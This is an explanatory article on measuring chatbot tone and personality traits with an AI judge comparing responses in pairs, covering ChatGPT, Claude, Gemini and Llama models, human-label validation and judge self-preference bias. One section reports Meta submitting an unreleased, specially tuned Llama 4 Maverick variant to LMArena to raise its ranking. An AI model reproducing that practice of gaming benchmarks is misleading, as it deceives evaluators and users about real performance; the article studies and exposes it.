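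Gemini changed more than ChatGPT on some tone traits. Its friendliness moved by 0.57, compared with 0.44 for ChatGPT, and its politeness moved by 0.65, compared with 0.47. Someone who uses a chatbot mostly for conversation might well have found the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro more jarring than the change in ChatGPT. An average over forty traits hides this because it gives bold type the same weight as empathy. It also includes traits such as offensiveness, which stayed at zero for every model and lowered all three averages.

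### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta used the name Llama 4 Maverick for two different models. On 5 April 2025, it released one with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick in second place, above GPT-4o and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had optimised the arena version "for conversationality" and had not released it.

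Users had already noticed that something was off. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article, describes many complaints that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. (A system prompt is a set of background instructions that the model receives before the user's message.)

LMArena's operators responded two days after the release. They said, in a statement that independent AI researcher Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences. They tightened their policies, published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles and promised to test the released version. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on LMArena. Meta's conduct was not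 explicitly against the site's rules. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise some of Llama 4's benchmark scores, and that the public version did not perform as well. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to get near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview covered by The Decoder that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

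#### Comparing them without access to the arena model

Nobody outside Meta could send new prompts to the arena version, which rules out most tests. But LMArena published battles that contain the users' prompts and the arena version's responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version, paired each new response with the stored one, and had the Gemini judge compare them. This test uses the public version of Maverick as the reference model instead of GPT-4o.

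Relative to the public version, the arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, which means that it was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs and less verbose in no more than 1.5%. It scored 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for both friendliness and complimenting the user's question, 0.87 for emotion and 0.84 for empathy. It was less concise (−0.75) and less formal (−0.37). It also followed requested output formats a little less strictly (−0.14), which suggests that its chatty style sometimes interfered with the task.

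The published battles support the main result without relying on an AI judge. The Decoder (2025) describes the arena version's responses as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

So many scores are above 0.8 that it is hard to draw conclusions about individual traits. The judge assessed all the traits together, and a long reply full of praise and exclamation marks could easily win on friendliness, emotion and empathy at once. The arena version may therefore have scored 0.84 for empathy only because it sounded warmer, without responding better to users' feelings.

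The test also can't show that the style earned the votes. Style is the obvious explanation, but the arena version may have differed in other ways that voters liked. The two sets of responses also came from slightly different setups. LMArena collected one set through its own site, and the researchers generated the other through an API (a connection for programs rather than people). Different settings could explain a slight difference in tone, but they are a poor explanation for this one because Meta confirmed that the models were different.

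### What a single reference model can hide

In the ten-model test, the judge compared Claude, Gemini, GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat only with GPT-4o, not with each other. How much this matters depends on the trait.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, it matters very little. Suppose the judge checks whether each response ends with a follow-up question, and votes "Both" or "None" whenever the two are alike. The model's wins are then the pairs where only its response ends with a question, and its losses are the pairs where only GPT-4o's does. Pairs where both do count once for each model and cancel out, so:

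strength = (model's rate of follow-up questions) − (GPT-4o's rate)

GPT-5-Chat's score of 0.46 means that the share of its replies with follow-up questions was 46 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-5.1-Chat's score of 0.07 means that its share was 7 points higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-5-Chat's share was therefore 39 points higher than GPT-5.1-Chat's, even though the judge never compared the two directly. These figures are approximate because the judge may sometimes choose one reply over the other when both end with a question.

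The subtraction doesn't work for traits that come in degrees, such as conciseness, friendliness or empathy. If GPT-4o answered every prompt in 300 words, model A in 250 and model B in 50, an accurate judge would pick A and B over GPT-4o every time. Both would score 1 for conciseness, even though B would win every direct comparison with A.

Models with scores near zero can also differ. One model might be warmer than GPT-4o about health questions and colder about work problems, and another the reverse. Their wins and losses would cancel out, and both would appear as empathetic as GPT-4o. The narrow gaps between the latest models on friendliness and politeness could hide such differences. The finding that models converge on compliments is more reliable, since a reply usually either compliments the question or doesn't.

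The example with A and B also illustrates saturation. Once a model wins nearly every pair, its score has almost no room to rise. If Meta had made another version of Maverick that was twice as verbose as the arena version, it could have scored at most 1 for verbosity against the public version, compared with the arena version's 0.97. Most scores in the ten-model test are well away from the limits, but GPT-5.1-Chat's verbosity score of −0.85 is fairly close to −1. A developer that kept shortening replies would soon need a terser reference model to see any change.

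The choice of reference also affects what a score means to users. The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, accessed through an API, as the reference. In the first version of their paper, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more bold type and emojis in ChatGPT than through the API. A newer model that scores above zero for bold type might therefore use no more of it than ChatGPT users were used to seeing.

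An old reference model has the advantage of not changing. The GPT-4o responses to the 500 prompts are public, so researchers can keep comparing new models with them even if OpenAI retires GPT-4o. The Maverick test also depended on stored responses.

### Prompts and settings

The prompts are real user messages from 2024, which is a considerable strength. But people visit Chatbot Arena mainly to try out models, and few arrive in distress. A profile based on these prompts probably describes how a model handles routine requests much better than how it comforts someone.

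The judge's choices on PRISM, the dataset of conversations on controversial topics, give some idea of how much the prompts matter. The judge picked one response over the other on avoidance in 30% of PRISM pairs, compared with 11% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The share was also higher on PRISM for empathy (36% versus 26%) and slightly higher for emotion (15% versus 11%). The two datasets also contain responses from different models, so the prompts probably don't explain the whole difference.

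Most of LMArena's prompts were not emotional appeals, yet the judge found more emotion in the response from the arena version of Llama Maverick in at least 87% of pairs. A model can thus show emotion even on everyday prompts, which seldom call for it. The low emotion scores of the ten models therefore mean that none of them was constantly emotional, as the arena version was. A model that showed emotion only when the situation called for it would still score near zero, and many users would be better served by such a model.

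The profiles also describe default behaviour. Some chatbot services let users choose a different personality or give standing instructions about tone, and a user who asks ChatGPT to be brief will see little of GPT-5-Chat's talkativeness. Findeis and colleagues think that many people keep the default, which seems likely. But companies can also add their own instructions, which may alter a chatbot's tone even for those users. The API scores are best read as describing the model before a company customises it.

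### Comparing every model with every other

The main alternative is to compare the other models with one another as well as with GPT-4o, and fit a Bradley-Terry ranking to the results. GPT-4o and the ten other models form 55 pairs, so comparing every pair on 500 prompts takes 27,500 judgements per trait, against 5,000 with a single reference. Adding a twelfth model takes 5,500 more judgements per trait instead of 500. Researchers can leave out some pairs, but each omission makes the ranking rely more on the Bradley-Terry formula.

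The formula itself wouldn't help if the only data were comparisons with GPT-4o. Each model's Bradley-Terry score would then depend only on how often it beat GPT-4o:

score = ln(wins / losses)

Suppose model A beats GPT-4o on conciseness in 90% of decided pairs and model B does so in 70%. Their Bradley-Terry scores are ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The difference of 1.35 implies that A would beat B about 79% of the time, but no pair in the data tests this prediction. It could be wrong if, for example, B's replies are so short on the 70% of prompts where it beats GPT-4o that it also beats A on most of them. The benefit comes from the direct comparisons, which Bradley-Terry combines.

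Comparing models directly with each other reduces saturation. A model that beats GPT-4o on verbosity in 99% of pairs might beat a more similar model in 70%, which leaves room to measure further changes. If a model wins every comparison with every opponent, though, saturation remains and no finite score fits the data best.

Bradley-Terry also has drawbacks for measuring personality. The standard formula can't use votes of "Both" or "None", so it would discard most pairs for a trait like emotion and lose the information that the trait was rarely relevant. The scores are also only relative to one another. If their average is set at zero, adding a new model shifts every existing model's score, whereas scores against a fixed GPT-4o stay comparable from one year to the next.

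To track changes between versions, researchers could keep GPT-4o as the common reference and also compare each model directly with its predecessor. This would probably work better than either design alone. It would show what users experience when a model is updated, which the present design can only estimate. It would also be cheap, because the ten models' responses are already public and researchers would only have to pay for the judge.

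### Newer models

The ten-model test is somewhat out of date. A development copy of the Feedback Forensics web app from November 2026 has profiles of 27 models, including Grok 4, Kimi K2, GLM 4.6 and several Mistral models, all compared with the same version of GPT-4o. The newest models it profiles from the three main families are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has no profile of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model. A few newer models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, appear in the app only as judges.

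The list also lacks Muse Spark, a model Meta introduced in April 2026. Unlike the Llama models, it was released without open weights, and Fortune reported that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's products. Outside researchers would therefore find it harder to collect 500 responses from it than from the public version of Maverick.

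## Checking the AI judge against human labels

The profiles of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama depend on an AI judge's votes. If people reading the same pairs would vote differently, the scores don't describe what users notice. Findeis and colleagues checked this on a small random sample of 101 pairs from their Chatbot Arena data. Two of them labelled every pair for ten traits without seeing the AI's votes.

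For each pair and trait, a labeller first decided whether the trait applied (relevance) and, if it did, which response showed more of it (choice). The AI judge makes both decisions in a single vote, by picking a response or answering "None" or "Both". Findeis and colleagues report agreement on relevance and agreement on choice separately.

The ten traits were the five that Chatbot Arena users seemed to reward most and the five they seemed to reward least, according to an earlier version of the toolkit that used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They include conciseness, avoidance and politeness, but not empathy, emotion, friendliness or enthusiasm. So the study did not directly check Gemini 2.5 Pro's empathy score of 0.30, or the finding that the ten models hardly differ in emotion.

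### Agreement on relevance and on choice

To compare the AI with both people at once, the researchers merged the two sets of human labels. If only one person thought a trait applied, they used that person's choice. If both thought it applied but picked different responses, the researchers marked the trait as irrelevant.

The table shows how often the labels agreed. The numbers in parentheses are kappa for the two people's agreement on relevance. Agreement on choice covers only the pairs where both sides found the trait relevant.

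| Trait | Relevance: two people | Choice: two people | Relevance: people and AI | Choice: people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Structured formatting | 0.73 (0.43) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Confident statements | 0.79 (0.10) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 0.90 (0.61) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Requested output format | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
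| Conciseness | 0.68 (0.23) | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Avoidance | 0.93 (0.55) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Refusing to answer | 0.98 (0.74) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Follow-up question | 0.90 (0.25) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Politeness | 0.78 (0.09) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.82 (0.34) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

On average, the AI agreed with the merged human label about as often as the two people agreed with each other. The AI figures are for a single vote by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also tried asking the judge three times and counting a choice only when all three votes matched. That raised mean agreement on choice to 0.95, but nearly half of the gain came from a single trait, following the requested output format. They decided the gain didn't justify three times the cost, so the published profiles use single votes.

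The labellers agreed less on relevance than on choice after correcting for chance, although their raw agreement was nearly as high. The mean kappa, which makes this correction, was 0.34 for relevance, compared with 0.60 for choice across the six traits where it could be calculated. For politeness, the labellers agreed on relevance in 78% of pairs. But if each had randomly marked politeness as relevant in 14% of pairs, they would still have agreed on about 76%, mostly because both would usually say that it doesn't apply. Their kappa was therefore only 0.09. Findeis and colleagues warn that, at equal agreement, kappa is lower for very rare or very common traits, so the figures for individual traits aren't strictly comparable. But the labellers also noticed that relevance was often more ambiguous than choice.

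This makes sense because judging relevance requires a threshold. Two replies to a question about tax may differ by one "please", and each rater must decide whether that counts as a difference in politeness. Comparing responses in pairs is supposed to spare raters from keeping a fixed standard in mind across hundreds of prompts, but judging relevance still partly requires one. Even follow-up questions, which ought to be easy to spot, had a kappa of only 0.25. Perhaps the labellers disagreed on whether a closing offer of more help counts as a follow-up question.

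### How much 101 pairs can show

Several of the perfect scores come from very few pairs. The published agreement rates and kappas imply that both labellers found a difference in politeness in only two or three pairs, and in avoidance in about five. For half of the ten traits, the number was three or fewer. The 0.50 for output format comes from only two pairs, one on which the labellers agreed and one on which they disagreed.

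For avoidance, the people and the AI agreed on every pair, but there were only somewhere between five and twelve pairs. Even twelve out of twelve is compatible with a true agreement rate below 80%, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. The evidence is much better for verbosity and conciseness, where the responses in most pairs differ.

A larger sample would help some of the untested traits more than others. The judge picks one response over the other for empathy in about 26% of Chatbot Arena pairs, so another 101 pairs would have included about 26 useful ones. It does so for emotion in 11% of pairs, so getting 50 useful ones would take about 450 pairs.

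Hiding the AI's votes stopped the two authors from copying them, but both knew the toolkit well and had probably discussed what its traits mean. Two strangers given only the one-line rule for avoidance might well agree less, but the researchers say they lacked the resources to recruit other labellers. They also used the same 101 pairs to choose Gemini from four candidate judges and to validate it, which may slightly inflate its figures.

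### How errors about relevance change a profile

A judge can agree well with human labels on choice and still give an inaccurate trait score. The score, strength, is wins minus losses divided by all pairs, so a pair the judge wrongly labels as no different counts in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator.

Suppose people find a new model more concise than GPT-4o in 80 of 100 pairs and less concise in 10. Its strength is (80 − 10) / 100 = 0.70. Now suppose the judge agrees with people whenever it picks a response, but answers "None" for half of the 80 pairs and half of the 10. It then records only 40 wins and 5 losses, which halves the strength to 0.35.

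Gemini probably makes this kind of mistake with conciseness. It matched the merged human label on choice 95% of the time but on relevance only 59%. When the researchers required three matching votes, which can only make the judge pick a response less often, agreement on relevance fell to 42%. So the judge more often missed differences that people saw than reported differences that they didn't.

The published profiles suggest that the judge overlooks a larger share of conciseness differences for some models than for others, so its misses could change the models' order as well as shrink their scores. GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.85 for verbosity and 0.79 for conciseness, which are nearly equal and opposite, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 for verbosity and only −0.45 for conciseness. If the judge often answers "None" when both replies are long, as its votes on Chatbot Arena pairs also suggested, the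 Gemini models are even less concise relative to GPT-4o than their profiles show.

The judge can also err in the opposite direction, by finding differences that people don't see. For confident statements, requiring three matching votes raised agreement on relevance from 0.67 to 0.82, which suggests that the judge often made this error when it voted only once. The extra votes cancel out if they split evenly between the two models. But if they all go to one model, for example because its replies are longer, 20 extra votes in 100 pairs shift the strength by 0.20. Agreement on choice can't reveal this problem, because it leaves out every pair where people saw no difference.

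### Do people agree about tone?

An AI judge can hardly agree with people about tone if people disagree with each other. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied what happens when a user tells a model to answer as, for example, a cardiologist. Three people and an AI judge went through the same yes-or-no checklists for 100 pairs of responses. Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between each person and the judge was 0.73 to 0.78 on whether a response contained the necessary steps and parts, 0.36 to 0.54 on whether its register (level of formality and choice of terms) suited the task, and 0.06 to 0.51 on whether the style stayed consistent through a conversation.

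The people also agreed poorly with one another on these two traits, so the poor agreement wasn't solely due to the judge. Ji and colleagues decided not to base any quantitative claims on them. Agreement was better on another of their style traits, whether the response reflected the assigned role. Kappa there was 0.77 to 0.83, probably because the role gave everyone something definite to compare the response with. The judge in Feedback Forensics isn't given a comparable reference.

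People also disagree about overall impressions. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged which conversation in each of 175 pairs the user would find more satisfying, with "About the same" as an option. They considered tone and fit with the user's style along with helpfulness and clarity. They gave the same answer only 47% of the time (kappa 0.19). Leaving out ties raised agreement to 65% (kappa 0.30). As in the 101-pair study, part of the disagreement was about whether there was a difference worth reporting.

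People agreed with the study's two AI judges 76% of the time, excluding ties, which was more often than they agreed with each other. This could happen even if the AI judges had no better taste than the people. Suppose each person gives the majority view 75% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise. Two such people will agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, while a judge that always gives the majority view will agree with each of them on 75%. The study's figures are close to these. An AI judge may therefore reflect the average reader's view fairly well even if it often disagrees with a particular reader.

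*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, found a similar difference between agreement on which qualities a comment mentions and agreement on whether it is favourable. People read written reasons for judgements of style and agreed almost perfectly on whether each one was favourable. Their kappa for whether it mentioned a quality was 0.34 for voice and naturalness and 0.27 for novelty. Three AI models doing the same task agreed with one another somewhat more on these qualities, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.47.

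The best evidence that people can agree about tone comes from *Artificial Impressions* (2025). Its annotators received a description of warmth as being good-natured, trustworthy, friendly and sincere. They read two messages and rated which was warmer on a four-point scale with no neutral option. Their agreement on which message was warmer, ignoring by how much, was substantial to near perfect.

These results make it plausible that people would usually agree with an AI judge about which of two replies is more empathetic, as long as the difference is clear and they know what to look for. I expect them to agree with it much less about how often empathy is relevant, and strength depends on both judgments.

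### Consistent judges can still be wrong

An AI judge can score consistently and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses three times each from 0 to 100. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of responses with the first model and 92.3% with the second, but the models' correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. The raters agreed closely with one another (the average correlation between pairs was 0.97), so human disagreement can't explain the mismatch. Both models also scored responses higher than the raters did, by about 23 and 10 points on average.

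These judges are much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they were scoring the overall quality of responses from GPT-2, a very old and small model. The numbers probably don't apply to current models judging tone, but they do show that repeating a vote tests only whether the judge is consistent.

AI judges can also agree with one another and still be inaccurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people scored analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but each AI judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations are low partly because the people agreed so little that their average score is mostly noise. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge's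 correlation with that average would be only about 0.5.

Bias can make a judge more consistent. A judge that always picks the first response, for example, will give the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of AI judges, found that highly consistent judges often had severe position bias. Shuffling the responses limits the harm from this bias. The paper also found that a judge's rank could change by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on verbosity may not do equally well on empathy.

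In the 101-pair study, the judge's agreement with people on relevance stayed close to 0.59 across three runs. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. The judge had the same problem with conciseness.

### Are the traits separate?

Two traits may measure much the same thing even if people and the judge agree on both. To check for this, Findeis and colleagues took the pairs where the judge found both traits relevant, and calculated kappa between its choices for one trait and its choices for the other. A positive kappa means that the judge tended to choose the same response for both traits. They also calculated the overlap in relevance, which is the number of pairs where both traits were relevant divided by the number where at least one was.

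Most of the reported links are unsurprising. The more concise response tended to be less verbose and to use less structured formatting, and the more avoidant response tended to be the one that refused to answer. The judge still distinguished avoidance from refusal. In the Chatbot Arena data, it picked one response as more avoidant in 11% of pairs but picked one for refusal in only 7%, so at least about a third of its avoidance votes came from pairs where it saw no difference in refusal. By the same reasoning, more than half of its empathy votes came from pairs where it saw no difference in emotion.

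When scores for two traits are correlated, the correlation alone can't show whether the responses combine both traits or the judge scores one trait based on the other. Deliberately changing one trait in the responses and checking which other scores change can help distinguish these explanations.

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another AI agent. They told GPT-5.2 to be emotional or rational, or gave it neither instruction. In some conversations, they also told it to have a high level of one Big Five trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that judges the Feedback Forensics profiles, then rated how strongly each trait came across.

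When no personality trait was specified, the emotional style made the model seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. The rational style made it seem more conscientious but less extraverted and less open. In casual chat, style accounted for about 64% of the variation in conscientiousness scores, while an explicit instruction to be conscientious accounted for about 7%. For agreeableness, the figures were about 45% and 10%.

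A single change of tone can move several trait scores, including ones that nobody meant to change. But no people rated these conversations, and Nagao and colleagues call the scores estimates by an AI. The emotional style may have made GPT-5.2 ramble, in which case a human reader would also find it less conscientious, or Gemini may associate emotional language with carelessness. Researchers could test this by adding emotional phrases to a reply while leaving its advice unchanged, then having both people and the judge compare the two versions for conscientiousness. The same test would work for empathy, whose scores in Feedback Forensics have not yet been checked against human ratings.

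## What happens when the AI judge is changed

The human labels cover only ten traits on 101 pairs, but a second AI judge can label everything the first one did. Findeis and colleagues gave the 4,971 pairs from their ten-model test to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which voted on the same forty traits as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment shows which parts of a profile depend on the choice of judge, but it can't show which judge is right when the two disagree.

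The researchers were mainly concerned about own-family bias, a judge's tendency to score models from its own developer differently from others. The judge was a Gemini model, as were three of the ten models. They ruled out an OpenAI model as the second judge because GPT-4o wrote one of the responses in every pair, so a bias towards OpenAI's models could affect every score.

### How the test isolates own-family bias

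If the Gemini judge rates Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite than the Claude judge does, it may favour Google's models, or it may give most models higher politeness scores. A difference-in-differences design separates these explanations by subtracting twice.

The first step is to subtract the Claude judge's score from the Gemini judge's score for each model. For politeness, this gives the following gaps:

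| Model | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.23 | −0.57 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | −0.22 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.18 | −0.42 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.07 | −0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.22 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.23 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
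| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.21 |

The average gap is 0.30 for the GPT models, 0.40 for the Gemini models and 0.12 for the Claude models. The GPT models are the baseline because neither judge belongs to their family, so their gap estimates how much higher the Gemini judge scores politeness in general.

The second step subtracts this baseline from the other two averages:

Gemini contrast = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10

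Claude contrast = 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18

If each judge gives its own family higher scores, the Gemini contrast will be positive and the Claude contrast will be negative, because the Claude judge's score is subtracted to get the gap. The politeness results fit this pattern, but the Gemini contrast comes entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two Gemini models have smaller gaps than the average GPT model, although a general preference for Google's models should have widened all three gaps.

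### Small averages and large differences

Averaged over the forty traits, replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge lowers the Gemini models' scores by 0.025 and raises the Claude models' scores by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. These changes are tiny, but both are in the direction we would expect if judges gave higher scores to models from their own family.

The average contrasts are tiny because large positive and negative contrasts cancel out. The Gemini contrast is 0.39 for confident statements and −0.39 for active engagement with the user, so together they add nothing to the average. The average absolute contrast is 0.111 for Gemini and 0.073 for Claude. After correction for multiple tests, 17 of the 40 Gemini contrasts and 13 of the 40 Claude contrasts are statistically significant.

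The average is also a poor measure of favouritism, because a higher score isn't better for every trait. A judge that favoured models from its own family would presumably score them higher on factual correctness and lower on avoidance, and these differences would partly cancel out too.

The largest contrast, 0.54 for Gemini, is for giving conclusions without full reasoning. The Gemini judge scored all ten models between −0.01 and 0.05 on this trait, so it can hardly have favoured any of them. The Claude judge's scores ranged from −0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Chat. The contrast therefore comes mostly from the Claude judge, which rated GPT-5.1-Chat's short replies as leaving out reasoning and the Gemini models' long replies as including it.

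### Empathy, emotion, avoidance and conciseness

The table gives the Gemini judge's score first and the Claude judge's second.

| Model | Empathy | Emotion | Avoidance | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.15 | −0.17 / −0.32 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.09 / −0.14 | −0.04 / −0.14 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.84 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.30 | −0.02 / 0.01 | 0.49 / 0.67 |
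| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 / −0.06 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.04 / 0.21 | −0.01 / −0.14 | −0.04 / −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.39 | −0.03 / −0.36 | −0.45 / −0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.03 / −0.10 | 0.01 / 0.19 | −0.03 / −0.20 | −0.19 / −0.51 |

The two judges' conciseness scores have the same direction for all ten models, but the Claude judge rates the Gemini models as much less concise than the Gemini judge does. The Claude judge also gives Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly equal and opposite scores for verbosity (0.75) and conciseness (−0.76), which the Gemini judge did not. This supports the earlier suspicion that the Gemini judge understated the verbosity of its own model family.

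Empathy scores have the same sign under both judges for eight of the ten models, and the other two models score close to zero under at least one judge. The drop in empathy scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is also similar under both judges (0.27 and 0.30). However, the highest-scoring model is Gemini 2.5 Pro under the Gemini judge and GPT-5.3-Chat under the Claude judge.

The emotion and avoidance scores change the most. The Claude judge rates Gemini 2.5 Pro as clearly more emotional than GPT-4o (0.39), and GPT-5.1-Chat as clearly more avoidant (0.32). The earlier conclusion that none of the ten models was strikingly emotional or avoidant on everyday prompts therefore depends on which judge is used.

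The scores seem to differ mainly because the Claude judge picks one response over the other more often than the Gemini judge does. The Claude judge's strength of 0.39 means it picked one response as more emotional in at least 39% of pairs. The Gemini judge's score of 0.05 has a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07, which is too narrow for it to have picked one in more than about 12% of pairs. On avoidance, the two judges rank the models similarly, with GPT-5.1-Chat highest and the three Gemini models lowest, but the Gemini judge usually treats the difference as too slight to count or the trait as not applicable.

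### Which findings hold up

For each trait, the researchers ranked the ten models by each judge's scores and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They left out offensiveness because the Gemini judge never marked it as applicable. The median correlation was 0.83. Even rankings from the same judge wouldn't correlate perfectly across different samples of prompts, because models with similar scores would change places. By resampling one judge's votes, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 0.927. Changing the judge therefore affects the rankings more than changing the prompts would, but most of the order stays the same.

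The judges also agreed on the sign of 95.5% of the scores that were significant under both. That figure excludes scores that only one judge found significant, including many of the disagreements about emotion and avoidance. A stricter count treats two scores as agreeing only if both are insignificant or both are significant with the same sign. By that count, the judges agreed on 78% of the scores for the Claude and GPT models and 68% for the Gemini models. Only seven of the 400 scores were significantly positive under one judge and significantly negative under the other.

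One of the seven affects the earlier finding that the model families became more alike in warmth. The next table shows the gap between the highest and lowest families, first using each family's oldest tested model and then its newest.

| Trait | Gap under the Gemini judge | Gap under the Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complimenting the question | 0.62 → 0.04 | 0.57 → 0.16 |
| Friendliness | 0.65 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.20 |
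| Empathy | 0.39 → 0.12 | 0.26 → 0.19 |
| Politeness | 0.69 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.23 |
| Conciseness | 0.62 → 0.76 | 1.02 → 1.27 |
| Bold and italics | 1.13 → 1.11 | 0.89 → 1.19 |

With Claude as the judge, the results still show convergence on compliments and friendliness. The convergence is much weaker on empathy. It disappears on politeness because the Claude judge never found Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o. ChatGPT's personality still changed the most under the Claude judge, with an average difference between a family's highest and lowest scores of about 0.44 for ChatGPT, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini.

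Findeis and colleagues changed their chart of trends over time after this test. An earlier version included casual language, but the judges disagreed too much about it. GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 under the Gemini judge and 0.63 under the Claude judge. The researchers replaced that trait with references to ethical considerations, on which the judges agree better. This was sensible, but it means the chart shows better agreement between judges than a typical trait would.

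### Self-preference or a different reading of the trait

Findeis and colleagues treat self-preference as only a possible cause. They say they can't tell whether a judge favors responses from its own model family or whether the two judges interpret a trait differently in a way that happens to match one family's style.

Their scores fit the second explanation better. The disagreement about casual language is largest for GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family. Relative to the GPT baseline, the Gemini judge also scores the Gemini models lower on engagement and use of examples than the Claude judge does, and higher on avoidance, which isn't especially flattering to Gemini. The baseline is also far from neutral, since GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat write unusually short replies. If the Claude judge considers short replies more casual and more confident, that would shift the GPT gaps,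 and therefore both contrasts, without any favouritism.

Other research has found AI judges to be biased towards their own model family when judging overall quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to compare responses from the same four families. No model judged its own responses. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for which response people preferred.

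Estimates of this bias depend heavily on the method. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families mixes the judge's bias with differences in response quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased (0.16) and the Yi judge looked fair (about 0), mostly because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst. When Awuni and colleagues instead kept the responses fixed and changed the judge, the bias was 0.076 for both families. The two-judge experiment also keeps the responses fixed, but with only two judges it can't show whether a contrast comes from one judge's bias or the other's.

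Judges may prefer responses from their own model family partly because those responses are more familiar. The words in responses from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it as those in other responses. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. A judge might similarly treat its own family's way of being polite as more natural. Self-preference would then be hard to separate from a different interpretation of the trait, even in principle.

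However, not every judge favors its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges preferred their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points more than the other judges did, but a Qwen judge preferred its own by 2.8 points less. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. Its Gemini judge rated descriptions written with Gemini 0.07 higher than its GPT judge did, but the gap was larger for descriptions written with Claude (0.09) and GPT (0.10). The GPT baseline is meant to remove this kind of general leniency.

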